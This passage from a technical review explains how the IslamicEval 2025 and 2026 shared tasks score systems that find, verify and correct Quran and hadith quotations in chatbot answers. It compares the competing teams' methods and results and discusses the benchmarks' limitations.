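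If the quoted text is in the cited collection but the number doesn't match any stored numbering scheme, the program should report that it couldn't confirm the number, because the citation may come from an edition it doesn't have. If the number is higher than that of the last hadith in every edition of the collection, the program can report that the number is wrong.

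## How do the IslamicEval shared tasks define and score the problem?

Most of the researchers who built the programs described so far also chose their own test material, so their results can't show which program works best. Elnawasany, for example, wrote the recitation validator's tests, and Hakak and colleagues tried their first program on only four altered verses.

A shared task makes results comparable by testing and scoring every team's system in the same way. The organisers define a problem, publish examples with expert answers, and later release test material without the answers. Each team runs its system on the test material and submits the output by a deadline for the organisers to score. *HalluScoring 2026* (2026) describes an Arabic competition of this kind and mentions two earlier ones on hallucination. The 2024 competition, Halwasa, used 10,000 Arabic sentences that annotators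 had marked for factual and linguistic correctness. IslamicEval followed in 2025.

### The three subtasks of 2025

IslamicEval 2025 had two tasks. Task 1 was quotation checking, and Task 2 was finding passages that answer a question. Mubarak and colleagues split Task 1 into three subtasks. For each, they calculated a trivial baseline, which is the score of a program that gives the same response every time:

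| Subtask | What the system has to do | Score | Trivial baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Find each quotation and label it as a verse or hadith | Macro F1, by character | 36.17% (mark nothing) |
| 1B | Judge each quotation correct or incorrect | Accuracy | 70.00% (call everything correct) |
| 1C | Give the right text for each wrong quotation, or say that none exists | Accuracy | 67.52% (say that none exists) |

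The organisers supplied the quotations for 1B and the wrong quotations for 1C, so a system's mistakes in one subtask didn't affect its score in the next. The separate scores show which steps a system is good at, but no score covers the whole process. If a system found 90% of the wrong quotations, recognised 90% of those as wrong, and properly handled 70% of the ones it recognised, it would properly handle only about 57% of all the wrong quotations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7).

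### The answers and the teams

The organisers count 1,506 answers, from 251 questions and six models. One model left five questions unanswered, so the real number is 1,501. The answers contain about 6,800 quotations, of which 53% are correct. The organisers divided the material by question:

| Part | Questions | Answers | Answers per subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 174 | 1,044 | Not divided |
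| Development | 25 | 150 | 50 |
| Test | 52 | 312 | 104 |

The teams' scores are consistent with test sets of 570 quotations in 1B and 308 in 1C, though Mubarak and colleagues don't report the sizes. One percentage point corresponds to about six quotations in 1B and three in 1C, so a small gap between two teams is weak evidence that one system is better.

The test questions were new to the teams, but the same six models produced both the development and test answers. A system could do well by learning how those models tend to introduce and distort quotations, but do worse on a newer chatbot. *HalluScoring 2026* addresses this by testing systems on unseen models as well as new questions.

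The teams also had few reliable examples to learn from, since the organisers hadn't finished revising the training set. ElKoumy and colleagues had so little data that they decided not to train their own model extensively, and instead gave an existing model a few examples. They counted 118 verses and 76 hadith in the development answers for 1A. About a third of those answers appear to contain no quotation, even though the organisers had told the models to cite evidence.

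Teams could submit test set results as often as they liked from 29 July to 8 August 2025, but only their last three submissions counted. Twenty accounts took part in 1A, but they belonged to only five teams. Three of those teams entered 1B and two entered 1C.

### The annotation rules

The annotators highlighted every passage that an answer presented as a verse or hadith, leaving out any punctuation around it. For each incorrect passage, they supplied the full standard text, or wrote "Wrong" if they could not find a valid correction.

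Surah 112, which has four short verses and begins "Say: He is God, the One", can show how the rules work:

| Quotation | Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 112:1 in full, without vowels | Correct | A missing diacritic is not an error |
| 112:1 in full, with one wrong vowel | Incorrect | A wrong diacritic is an error |
| 112:1 without the word "Say" | Incorrect | An incomplete verse is an error |
| 112:1 in full, but labelled 2:1 | Correct | Annotators don't have to check references |
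| All four verses together, with one wrong letter in the last | Incorrect | One error makes the whole quotation wrong |

Because of the last rule, a model's accuracy depends partly on how it lays out its answers. If an answer introduces the four verses separately, the annotator marks three correct quotations and one incorrect one, but if it runs them together, the annotator marks a single incorrect quotation.

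The rule on incomplete text is stricter than some of the teams' programs. Omayrah and colleagues accepted a hadith quotation if it appeared unbroken inside a stored hadith, because genuine partial quotations are common. ElKoumy and colleagues told their model to accept part of a verse as a match and to ignore diacritics. Both programs would approve some quotations that the annotators should have rejected.

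Even so, the program by ElKoumy and colleagues was the most accurate in 1B. Perhaps few of the test quotations were wrong only because of a missing phrase or a wrong vowel. The annotators may also have accepted some of these, as the organisers did with the shortened verse 27:65 in their worked example.

Mubarak and colleagues define verification as checking that a quotation exists in the sources and that the answer cites it correctly, but the 1B score measures only whether the quotation exists.

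Three linguists from Egypt with expertise in Islamic studies annotated the answers, one person per answer. The organisers' later reviews probably caught many mistakes, but no two annotators worked on the same answer independently, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed. They would probably agree on whether a verse has a missing word. It is harder to decide whether a garbled verse is close enough to a real one to have a correction, and that decision determines the right answer in 1C.

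### How 1A scores the search for quotations

A 1A system gives the positions of the first and last characters of each quotation, such as 0 and 72. The organisers then treat every character in the answer as part of a verse, part of a hadith, or neither, and compare the system's labels with the annotator's.

They calculate a score for each of these three classes. Precision is the share of the characters a system puts in a class that really belong there. Recall is the share of the characters belonging to a class that the system finds. F1 combines the two:

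F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer has 100 characters, including a 40-character verse. The system marks 50 characters: the whole verse and the ten characters after it.

| | Characters in the class | Characters the system put there | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 40 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Other text | 60 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 83% | 0.91 |

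Macro F1 is the plain average of the class F1 scores, which is 0.90 for these two classes. The organisers chose it because most of the text in the answers isn't quotation, so a system could label most characters correctly without finding any quotations. A system that marked nothing in this example would get 60% of the characters right, but its F1 would be 0 for the verse and 0.75 for the other text, for a macro F1 of 0.375.

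The example has no hadith, so its score also depends on how the organisers treat an empty class. The score is 0.90 if they leave the class out, 0.60 if they count it as 0, and 0.93 if they count it as 1. Mubarak and colleagues don't say which they did, but the published baseline of 36.17% suggests that they didn't pool all the test answers and average the three classes. The baseline program marks nothing, so it gets 0 for verses and 0 for hadith, and that method would give it at most 33.3%.

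The organisers may have scored each answer separately and then averaged the results. This could raise the baseline's score, because marking nothing is correct for an answer with no quotations. Comparisons between a new system and the published results should use the organisers' scoring program, because treating empty classes differently could change the score considerably.

Scoring by character gives a system partial credit when it gets a boundary slightly wrong, but it also gives long quotations more weight than short ones. If an answer quotes one verse of 200 characters and four of ten characters each, a system that finds only the long one has a precision of 100% and a recall of 83%. Its F1 for verses is 0.91, although it missed four of the five. Diacritics add to a quotation's weight too, because a computer stores each one as a separate character.

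### How 1B and 1C score verdicts and corrections

In 1B, accuracy is the share of quotations that the system labels correctly. About 399 of the 570 test quotations are correct, so a system that approved every quotation would score 70%. A score of 80% is only ten points above that baseline.

Accuracy also treats two very different mistakes as equally bad. Suppose two checkers judge the 570 quotations:

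| | Correct quotations rejected | Wrong quotations approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 0 | 57 | 90% |
| Checker B | 57 | 0 | 90% |

Checker A misses a third of the 171 wrong quotations, while Checker B catches them all but wrongly flags 57 correct ones. Mubarak and colleagues list the different consequences of these two kinds of mistake among the task's challenges, but the official score doesn't reflect the difference.

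Rushdi and colleagues point out that every system had to label every quotation. Under this format, a low-confidence guess can only help a system's score, whereas a real assistant should often warn the user that the quotation is unverified.

Under the final rules for 1C, a correction counts only if it matches the annotator's text exactly. The competition's home page, by Mubarak and colleagues, instead lists word error rate, which would have given partial credit to a correction with one wrong word. The organisers chose exact matching because even a small change can alter the meaning of a verse or hadith. Before comparing the texts, though, they removed some default diacritics, such as the sukun, which shows that a consonant has no vowel.

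An exact match is a fairer test for verses than for hadith. If an annotator copied al-Bukhari's version of a hadith from a website and a system returned Muslim's version from the file of the Six Books, the two texts wouldn't match, though both are genuine. Mubarak and colleagues don't mention accepting alternative versions.

The 1C score also combines the ability to restore a damaged quotation with the ability to recognise that an invented one has no source. About 208 of the 308 wrong quotations in the test have no correction. A program that always offers a correction therefore can't score above about 32%, even if it restores the other 100 or so perfectly. Never offering a correction scores 67.52%, which is more than one of the two teams that entered achieved. Reporting the two groups separately would show how many quotations each system had repaired.

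### What changed in 2026

The second edition was part of ArabicNLP 2026, a conference in Budapest that shares its venue with EMNLP, a larger language technology conference. Magdy announced this edition in June 2026, with training data due on 1 July and final submissions on 1 August.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What systems look for | Verses and hadith | Verses, matns, isnads and claimed sources |
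| Subtasks | Find, judge, correct | Find, judge, correct, assess relevance |
| References | Ignored | Judged if the quoted text is correct |
| Model size | No limit | At most 13 billion parameters |

Suppose an answer says that Ibn Umar heard the Prophet list the five pillars of Islam, quotes the hadith, and adds "narrated by al-Bukhari". In 2025, a system had to find only the words of the hadith. In 2026, it also has to mark the narrator as the isnad and al-Bukhari as the claimed source. IslamicEval (2026) presents this division as a way to see more precisely where hallucinations occur. The change partly closes the largest gap in the 2025 rules. An answer with genuine wording and a false reference no longer counts as fully correct, but *subtask 2* still skips the reference when the scripture is wrong.

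1A's successor, *subtask 1*, still uses character-level macro F1 but has five classes, including one for text that belongs to none of the four fragment types. The new categories also change the effect of small mistakes, because claimed sources are usually much shorter than verses. If a system marks five characters too many around a 100-character verse, the F1 for that verse is 0.98. The same mistake around a ten-character source gives 0.80. Since every class has equal weight in the average, a system that makes small boundary errors on claimed sources could lose more points than one that makes the same errors on verses.

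The size limit excludes some of the strongest systems from 2025. The model that ElKoumy and colleagues used in 1A has 235 billion parameters, 18 times the new limit. Al Adel and colleagues, who came first in 1A, used OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. The organisers don't explain the limit in their announcement, but it makes the competition more affordable for small teams, and other researchers can run models of this size themselves. However, the 2026 scores won't measure what the best available models can do, and a lower score than in 2025 wouldn't necessarily mean that the new test is harder.

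Each of the four subtasks has its own dataset, and teams can enter any of them separately. As in 2025, no single score therefore measures how well a system handles an answer from start to finish. The correction subtask (subtask 3) covers only verses and matns, so systems don't have to replace a false reference with the right one. Corrections must match the spelling and diacritics in the organisers' files. The judging subtask still allows only two labels, correct and incorrect.

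The June announcements give no dataset sizes. As of early December 2026, an overview paper with the sizes, number of teams and results seems hard to find, though the conference proceedings may include one. At least one outsider has prepared data for the judging subtask. Arabov's *The Holy Quran* (2026) is a copy of the Quran meant for comparing quotations with genuine verses and for generating training examples. It contains Tanzil's "Simple Clean" text, which has no diacritics. If wrong vowels still count as errors in 2026, a system relying on this file alone couldn't detect them.

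The relevance subtask fills another gap, since the 2025 annotators didn't consider whether a quotation was relevant to the question. An accurately quoted verse about inheritance would have counted as correct even in response to a question about fasting. But judging relevance is much more subjective than checking wording. For the 2025 question-answering task, Mubarak and colleagues had three specialists independently judge how well each passage answered a question, using four labels. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.283 for Quran passages and 0.235 for hadith, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A simple choice between relevant and irrelevant might produce more agreement, but the organisers will need several annotators per quotation to find out.

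## How well do systems find quotations and judge whether they are correct?

In IslamicEval 2025, the best system for finding quotations had a character-level macro F1 of 90.06%, compared with 36.17% for a trivial baseline. The best system for judging whether quotations were correct had an accuracy of 89.82%, compared with 70.00% for a trivial baseline. These scores come from different teams and use different metrics, so they don't show that any one system can find and correctly judge nine in ten quotations.

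### Finding the quotations

Mubarak and colleagues give these scores for the five teams:

| Team | Method | Overall | Verses | Hadith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BurhanAI | Reasoning model that can run code | 90.06% | 89.47% | 86.99% |
| HUMAIN | Language model that copies the answer and adds tags | 87.20% | 86.61% | 85.11% |
| TCE | Language model prompted with examples | 86.11% | 86.60% | 80.51% |
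| Isnad AI | Small model trained on generated examples | 66.97% | 72.39% | 48.94% |
| mucAI | No paper submitted | 44.88% | 46.24% | 29.80% |

The competition required the exact position of each quotation's first and last character. Language models can often recognise a quotation but are bad at counting characters, so Al Adel and colleagues, the BurhanAI team, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a tool for running code. The model picked out each quotation and wrote a short Python program to calculate where it began and ended. The system then used fixed rules to search the 64 characters on either side for clues to whether the quotation was a verse or a hadith, and to trim stray punctuation.

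The same team also fine-tuned a smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, on 460 examples. About 70% came from the competition's development data, and a larger model wrote the rest. The fine-tuned model scored 87.10% and was cheaper and faster to run.

Al Adel and colleagues' detailed comparison offers only weak support for their conclusion that small models can beat large ones at this task. They draw this conclusion because neither GPT-5 nor the full-size o3 produced one of their three best results. But the comparison gives o4-mini a score of 0.81, well below its official result, and lists GPT-5 on its "low" setting twice, at 0.81 and 0.70. With that much variation for one model, the ranking could easily change in another run.

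Omayrah and colleagues, from the Saudi company HUMAIN, avoided counting by having their model copy out the whole answer and put brackets around each quotation, with a tag for verse or hadith. Models sometimes change a space, a punctuation mark or a word when they copy, so a program lines up the copy with the original and transfers the brackets to the original. This step would also matter in a real checker, because a model might correct a misquoted verse while copying it. A checker that used the copy would then approve a quotation that readers still see with the error.

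HUMAIN's results depended heavily on the model. On the development data, GPT-4o scored 81.1%, the Saudi model ALLaM-34B 77.2%, and Jais-13B only 12.9%. However, GPT-4o added tags, while ALLaM and Jais had to list the character positions themselves, which is probably harder. GPT-4o also missed more than it wrongly marked, with a precision of 87.4% and a recall of 75.7%.

ElKoumy and colleagues, the TCE team, cut each answer into pieces of up to 800 characters and gave them to Alibaba's large model Qwen3-235B. They gave the model a list of phrases that introduce scripture, such as "God Almighty said", and instructed it to extract only text that follows one of them, without correcting or completing the quotation. A program then searched the answer for the extracted words and discarded any extract less than 90% similar to the text it found there.

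Requiring an introductory phrase reduces false alarms from ordinary prose that shares words with the Quran, but it may miss verses quoted without one. Giving the model pieces of answers instead of whole answers raised macro F1 on the development data from 0.719 to 0.765.

*Isnad AI at IslamicEval 2025* (Emad Eldin, 2025) describes a program that built training data for AraBERT, an Arabic model that labels each piece of a text instead of writing new text. The program took genuine verses and hadith, made extra copies of the verses without diacritics, and inserted the texts into templates with phrases like "narrated by al-Bukhari". It produced 133,725 examples, 93,099 for training and the rest for validation.

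This worked much better than the alternatives Emad Eldin tried. Basic fine-tuning without the generated examples scored 44.70% on the test. Looking up the text in a database of scripture scored 34.80%, slightly worse than marking nothing. A plain lookup can't find quotations with wrong wording, which are the ones a checker most needs to find.

AraBERT's training examples had a similar weakness, because they contained only genuine scripture. Emad Eldin suggests adding altered quotations in future. Mubarak and colleagues take Isnad AI's low score as evidence that rules and patterns can't handle the variety of chatbot answers. But Isnad AI used rules only to build its training data, and TCE's much better system also relied on a list of introductory phrases. The gap could equally come from AraBERT being far less capable than GPT-4o or Qwen3-235B.

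### How TCE judges a quotation

TCE had the best judging system. For each quotation, it receives the text and a label saying whether it is a verse or a hadith. It then works as follows:

1. **Search for candidates.** For a verse, each word in the quotation votes for every verse that contains it. Verses score higher if the matching words are close together and in the same order, and if they make up a large share of the verse. For a hadith, the program compares short runs of characters, giving more weight to rare ones.
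2. **Merge neighbours.** The program joins neighbouring verses in its list of 20 results, so that a quotation that runs across two verses can still match. It doesn't do this for hadith.
3. **Ask a language model.** GPT-4o sees the quotation beside one candidate and answers "True" or "False". The prompt demands a literal match for verses, apart from diacritics and spacing, but allows small changes in wording or order for hadith.
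4. **Stop at the first "True".** The quotation then counts as correct. If GPT-4o rejects every candidate, the quotation counts as incorrect.

Suppose a chatbot writes *wahid* for *ahad* in 112:1, the mistake that Elnawasany's validator failed on. Verse 6:19 contains all four quoted words and gets four votes, while 112:1 gets three. But three words are 75% of 112:1, and four are less than 14% of 6:19, so 112:1 scores higher on the share of the verse matched. Even if 6:19 came first, GPT-4o should reject it because the four words don't occur there as a continuous phrase. It should then reject 112:1 because the last word differs. The system can therefore give the right verdict without identifying the verse the chatbot meant.

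Stopping at the first "True" saves money but makes the system lenient, because one mistaken "True" approves a false quotation, while a genuine quotation fails only if GPT-4o rejects every candidate. If GPT-4o wrongly approved 1% of candidates, and its mistakes were independent, a false quotation with 20 candidates would have an 18% chance of passing.

The results on the development data, which had 100 wrong quotations and 147 correct ones, fit this pattern:

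| Model giving the verdict | Wrong quotations approved | Correct quotations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, with diacritics removed | 31 | 2 |
| Gemma 12B | 63 | 2 |
| Gemma 4B | 77 | 3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy was 90%, but it missed 22 errors, more than a fifth of the total, and 19 of those were in Quran verses. With Gemma 12B, a smaller Google model, the system missed most of the errors but was still 74% accurate because it approved nearly all the correct quotations.

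The effect of removing diacritics is odd, since the prompt tells the model to ignore them. ElKoumy and colleagues think diacritics help a model understand the Quran's wording. Another possibility is that GPT-4o didn't fully follow the instruction and rejected some verses for wrong vowels, which the competition's rules count as errors.

### Language models and plain text matching

The judging scores on the test data were close. The percentages imply a test set of 398 verses and 172 hadith:

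| Team | Overall | Verses | Hadith |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCE | 89.82% | 91.21% | 86.63% |
| BurhanAI | 88.60% | 89.45% | 86.63% |
| HUMAIN | 86.14% | 90.20% | 76.74% |

TCE beat BurhanAI by seven quotations, all of them verses, so another test set could easily reverse their order. HUMAIN's gap on hadith is more informative, because it judged 17 fewer of the 172 hadith correctly than either of the other teams.

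BurhanAI combines a language model's verdict with a series of searches that stops at the first confident match. It first compares hashes, which find identical texts almost instantly, and then looks for a match without diacritics or punctuation. If these fail, it compares short runs of characters, then meanings, then the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and finally the words and letter groups they share. The system equalled TCE's score on hadith, even though it uses a cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini, for the verdict.

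HUMAIN's system judges quotations by comparing texts, without using a language model. It accepts a verse if the similarity score, based on the longest sequence of characters shared by both texts, is at least 0.90. For a hadith, it removes diacritics and other spelling differences, then checks that the quotation appears unbroken within a stored hadith. If a quotation contains several verses, the system splits it at separators such as asterisks or verse numbers and checks each verse.

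For verses, this simple method did about as well as TCE's GPT-4o, with 359 correct verdicts compared with 363. Ordinary software compares text reliably, so a language model adds little once both texts have the same spelling. But because HUMAIN accepts a score of 0.90, it lets through a long verse with one wrong letter. On the development data, an exact comparison gave fewer false approvals but found only 85% of the correct verses, compared with 93% for the looser one. The team attributes the lower figure to differences in script and diacritics, so better normalisation might allow an exact comparison that rejects fewer correct verses.

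Exact comparison works less well for hadith because their wording varies. HUMAIN's exact comparison recognised only 76% of the correct hadith in the development data, though 97% of the hadith it approved were correct. GPT-4o can accept a quotation with a reordered phrase, which explains at least part of TCE's ten-point lead on hadith. This tolerance could also lead it to approve a wording that no collector recorded.

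It is unclear whether verses or hadith are harder to judge. On the development data, GPT-4o was right about 88.9% of the verses and 94.0% of the hadith. ElKoumy and colleagues concluded that verses are harder because the Quran allows no variation. But on the test data, accuracy was higher for verses (91.21%) than for hadith (86.63%). The development data contained only 67 hadith, too few for a firm conclusion.

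### What happens when a system has to do both

Because the organisers supplied the quotations for the judging task, its scores leave out any mistakes in finding them. In a real checker, those mistakes affect the verdict in different ways:

- **It misses a quotation.** Nothing checks the text, so any error reaches the reader.
- **It includes an extra word.** The quotation no longer matches its source, so a strict judge rejects genuine scripture.
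- **It cuts off a word.** TCE and HUMAIN accept excerpts, so a genuine quotation still passes. But if the missing word was the wrong one, the misquotation passes too.
- **It labels a hadith as a verse.** The judge searches the Quran, finds nothing and reports a genuine hadith as false.

GPT-4o caught 78% of the wrong quotations in TCE's development data. If a checker found 90 of 100 wrong quotations with the right boundaries and then caught 78% of those, about 30 of the 100 would reach the reader without a warning.

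The 90 in this example is an assumption, because character-level scores don't measure how many quotations a system finds. Isnad AI scored 65.08% on the development data, yet Emad Eldin's error analysis shows it found 78 quotations and missed 101. The stronger systems probably have a smaller gap between their score and the share of quotations they find, but their papers give only character-level scores.

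Wrong quotations may also be harder to find than correct ones. A model is likely to recognise a famous verse even without an introduction, but a garbled verse may look like ordinary prose. If so, multiplying the scores for finding and judging quotations would overstate how well a complete checker works. Running a finder and a judge together on the same answers, and counting how many wrong quotations they flag, would show whether it does.

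### Later and smaller models

*Jais 2* (2026) introduces a new generation of the Arabic model Jais, from the university MBZUAI and the companies Inception and Cerebras. It reports that the 70-billion-parameter version reached 81.38% accuracy on the IslamicEval judging task, slightly below the 83.00% of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B.

These scores aren't directly comparable with the official 2025 results because they seem to come from the development set, not the test set. Every percentage that *Jais 2* reports for this task is consistent with a total of 247 quotations, the size of the development set, and not with the 570 in the test set. Approving every quotation would score 59.5% on the development set and 70% on the test set. TCE's system with GPT-4o scored 90.3% on the development set.

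*Jais 2* attributes the 70B model's result to religious knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that the model judged quotations from memory. If so, TCE's advantage probably comes in large part from searching for the source first, though GPT-4o may also be the better model.

The small models did badly. ALLaM-7B scored 59.11%, about what a system would score by approving every quotation, and the 8B version of Jais 2 scored 62.35%. ALLaM-7B had quoted verses more accurately than the other small models without search in the 2025 competition, so a model can evidently reproduce many verses without being able to tell when one has been changed.

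IslamicEval 2026 limits models to 13 billion parameters. Results for its finding and judging tasks (subtasks 1 and 2) still seem hard to find, but the 2025 papers suggest that the limit may lower scores only slightly for finding quotations. In TCE's development tests, Qwen3-8B had a macro F1 of 0.751, compared with 0.765 for the 235B model.

How much a limit on model size affects judging depends on the system's design. TCE's system approved almost three times as many wrong quotations when Gemma 12B replaced GPT-4o. HUMAIN's judge compares texts without using a language model's verdict, so it would fit under any size limit. Fine-tuning could also make a small model a much better judge than Gemma was with only a few examples in its prompt.

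### Recent models and recitation mistakes

In *What Counts as a Mistake?*, Al Mdfaa, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2026) gave the newest models a related test on Quran recitation, using speech recognition transcripts of people reciting from memory. A reviewer compared 100 recordings with the Quran, marked 162 differences and labelled each one, for example as a wrong word, a missing word, a harmless repetition or an accepted spelling.

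The models didn't judge the recitations directly. Each had 20 minutes to write a program that would do so, using a guide to the labels, 20 worked examples and a collection of unlabelled transcripts. The researchers then ran the programs on the 100 recordings. A program got full credit for a difference only if it found roughly the right words and gave them the right label:

| Program | F1 for place and label | F1 for place only |
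|---|---|---|
| By Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| By GPT-6 Astra | 0.892 | 0.934 |
| By Claude Opus 5 | 0.880 | 0.931 |
| By GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.875 | 0.938 |
| By Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.856 | 0.912 |
| By Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.797 | 0.878 |
| By Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | 0.873 |
| By gpt-oss-120B | 0.143 | 0.187 |
| Simple word comparison | 0.525 | 0.826 |

The simple comparison could usually find where a transcript differed from the Quran but often couldn't determine whether the difference was a mistake. Seven of the eight models wrote programs that did this much better. The program written by the eighth, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, didn't normalise Arabic spelling, so it reported a wrong word almost everywhere.

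The good programs rarely raised false alarms about correct verses. GPT-6 Astra's program flagged none of the 233 verses in which the reviewer had found no differences. The six working programs that the researchers analysed together raised three false alarms in 1,398 decisions about these verses.

Those six programs did worst on accepted spellings, labelling only 24% of them correctly and mostly calling the rest wrong words. Five of the seven differences that all six mislabelled involved the same rule, about a final letter that reciters don't lengthen before certain words. The guide accepts this spelling only in specific contexts, and the models were given just one worked example of an accepted spelling. A developer who wants a quotation checker to accept such differences would probably have to list them.

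Al Mdfaa and colleagues tested each model only once, and one reviewer made all the labels, so the small differences between the best models mean little. The task was easier than checking a chatbot's answers in one respect, because the programs received the correct verse for each recitation and didn't have to search for it. The transcripts had no vowel errors to detect. But reciters repeat themselves and correct their own mistakes, which chatbots seldom do in written answers.

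### Why judging a whole answer is a different task

*HalluScoring 2026* includes a task on false answers to Islamic questions, but the systems judge the entire answer, not just its quotations. Each system receives a question and a chatbot's answer, decides whether the answer contains a hallucination, and then chooses the correct answer from six options. The rules forbid looking anything up and limit models to 13 billion parameters.

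The questions come from HalluTruthQA, a set of 4,000 Arabic questions divided equally among Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. One model, Fanar-1-9B, answered all of them. Experts supplied the correct answers, and annotators marked the false passages in the model's answers and explained what was wrong.

In *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, Khaled Ziani fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B to detect false answers and choose the correct option. The training data included 5,000 answers in which Ziani had altered verses or hadith. Ziani reports a macro F1 of 0.928 for detection and an accuracy of 89.5% for choosing the correct option, giving a combined score of 0.912.

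Ziani's score of 0.928 is higher than the best score in the organisers' results, 0.882, but Ziani's system doesn't appear in those results, and the two scores are calculated differently. The organisers give credit for the right option only if the system also judged the answer correctly, whereas Ziani counts every right option. The paper lists 600 HalluTruthQA questions among its training data and also says it used 600 for evaluation, while the official test had 200. If any of the training and evaluation questions overlap, the model was trained on some of the answers, and 0.928 is too high.

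Even a reliable score of 0.928 wouldn't mean that the model checks quotations better than TCE's system. The model has to rely on what it learned in training, while a quotation checker can consult the text of the Quran. The model also gives one verdict on the whole answer, so the reader can't tell whether the problem is a date, a name or a verse.

Checking a quotation's wording and judging the whole answer can give opposite results. In one of Ziani's examples, Fanar credits a prayer to the prophet Hud. The prayer appears in the Quran at 7:89, but in the story of another prophet, Shuayb. A quotation checker should approve the wording, but a system that judges the whole answer should reject it. Ziani's model accepted the answer.

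In another example, Fanar was asked which verse makes fasting obligatory. The reference answer is 2:183, but Fanar gave 2:185, which also commands fasting in Ramadan. An accurate quotation of 2:185 would pass a wording check. The benchmark marks Fanar's answer as false, though Ziani argues it is defensible.

Detectors that work without a source text may also do much worse on unfamiliar questions. In the part of *HalluScoring 2026* that covers several subjects, the winning system's AUC-ROC was 94.13 on the development data and 77.17 on the test. AUC-ROC measures how well a system ranks false answers above true ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. The test used only questions the organisers chose because chatbots tend to get them wrong.

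## Can a wrong quotation be corrected automatically?

Software can sometimes correct a wrong quotation, but the systems tested so far do little better overall than labelling every wrong quotation uncorrectable, which would have scored 67.52% in IslamicEval 2025. HUMAIN's system gave the right response to 68.18% of the wrong quotations in that test, and BurhanAI's to 66.56%. Both systems probably corrected some misquotations, but they also seem to have given genuine scripture as the correction for text that a chatbot had made up.

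### Was there a source, and which one?

A correction system has to decide whether a wrong quotation is based on a real text and, if so, which one. The organisers' example on the 2025 competition's *subtask 1* page includes two easy cases, one with a real source and one without. The hadith about the keys of the unseen has an altered ending, so the correction is obvious. The passage about Solomon's expenditure has no source, so the system should not offer a correction.

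Many cases are less clear. Omayrah and colleagues, the HUMAIN team, found that the hardest were quotations that share a subject with a real verse, such as an episode from the same story, but few of its words. An annotator marked the nonsensical "verse" as correctable, and the replacement appears to be 26:80, in which Abraham says that God heals him when he is ill. A system that sensibly offered no correction would have lost a point.

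Even when a quotation clearly has a source, the closest text isn't always the intended one. Mubarak and colleagues define a correction as the closest matching verse or hadith, but instruct annotators in their guidelines to work out which one was intended. If a chatbot writes *wahid* instead of *ahad* in 112:1, all four words of the misquotation occur in 6:19, but 112:1 is plainly the intended verse. Shared openings cause a similar problem, because a quotation that starts correctly and then goes wrong may fit two or three verses equally well. Elnawasany sorted the 1,030 verses with ambiguous four-word openings into 369 groups.

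A verse number in the answer could settle many of these cases, though neither team describes using one. It can also lead to a wrong correction. Correcting the British sermon by its reference, 33:10, would have put a genuine verse about a moment of terror into a passage about thinking well of God.

The system also has to return the right amount of text. Under the annotation guidelines, a correction must have as many verses as the intended quotation, so if a chatbot garbles a quotation of two verses, the correction must include both in full.

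### How HUMAIN's system looks for a correction

The system first removes diacritics, punctuation and minor spelling differences. It narrows the search with two indexes, one of whole words and one of three-character runs, then tries three kinds of match:

1. **Exact match.** If the whole simplified quotation occurs inside a stored verse or hadith, the system returns the stored text.
2. **Longest common subsequence.** The system finds the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The similarity has to reach 0.85 for a verse or 0.75 for a hadith.
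3. **Reranking.** A small language model compares the meaning of the quotation with that of the 20 best candidates. The system combines this score with the character score, and declares the quotation uncorrectable if the result is below the threshold.

Exact matching can correct some quotations that the organisers have already established are wrong. A shortened verse counts as wrong, and so does a verse with one wrong vowel, but in both cases the letters that remain are correct, so the system can find the verse and return it in full. Exact matching is less useful for a short phrase that many verses share, such as "O you who believe".

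The common subsequence handles small changes well, and a quotation with *wahid* in place of *ahad* would easily pass the 0.85 threshold. Quotations that are both shortened and altered are harder to match. If a chatbot quotes half a verse and changes a word, the exact match fails, and the character similarity can't be much above 0.67 even by a generous formula.

The reranker may make some of these quotations correctable, depending on how much weight its score has. Omayrah and colleagues give one of the two scores a weight of 0.7 but don't specify which. Suppose a hadith scores 0.95 for meaning and 0.50 for characters. If meaning has the larger weight, the combined score is about 0.82, and the system offers the hadith as a correction. If characters have the larger weight, the combined score is about 0.64, and the system labels the quotation uncorrectable. Relying on meaning helps with paraphrases,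 but it also makes it easier to match an invented hadith to a real one on the same subject.

The team tested three versions:

| Version | Verse threshold | Hadith threshold | Development score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subsequence only | 0.70 | 0.65 | 54.60% | 57.48% |
| With exact match | 0.85 | 0.70 | 60.13% | 65.91% |
| With exact match and reranker | 0.85 | 0.75 | 72.74% | 68.18% |

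Each added method appears to have improved the results, but the team also raised at least one threshold each time. A higher threshold makes the system offer fewer corrections, and offering none was the right response about two thirds of the time. Some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, could therefore come from the system offering no correction more often. The reranker version gained more than 12 points on the development data but only about two on the test data, so its settings may have suited the development data unusually well.

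### How BurhanAI's system does it

Al Adel and colleagues, the BurhanAI team, corrected quotations with the same series of searches they used to judge them, starting with an exact search and getting steadily looser. For the quotation about the keys of the unseen, the exact and diacritic-free searches fail because the error is in a letter, but the third search, which compares three-character runs, should find the source. A heavily reworded hadith would probably reach the semantic search, which compares embeddings and then reranks the results.

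This design suits damaged quotations better than invented ones. An invented verse fails the strict searches and moves to the looser ones, where common Quranic words and endings will give it some resemblance to real verses. There is always a closest verse, so the result depends on how close a match the system requires. Al Adel and colleagues don't give their thresholds.

After the search, the system prompts gpt-4.1-mini to correct the quotation to the standard text with the right diacritics. A language model can introduce a new error if it writes out the verse itself, and the team acknowledges that it hasn't investigated hallucinations in its system's output. It would be safer to have the model choose a stored verse by number and let ordinary software copy the text.

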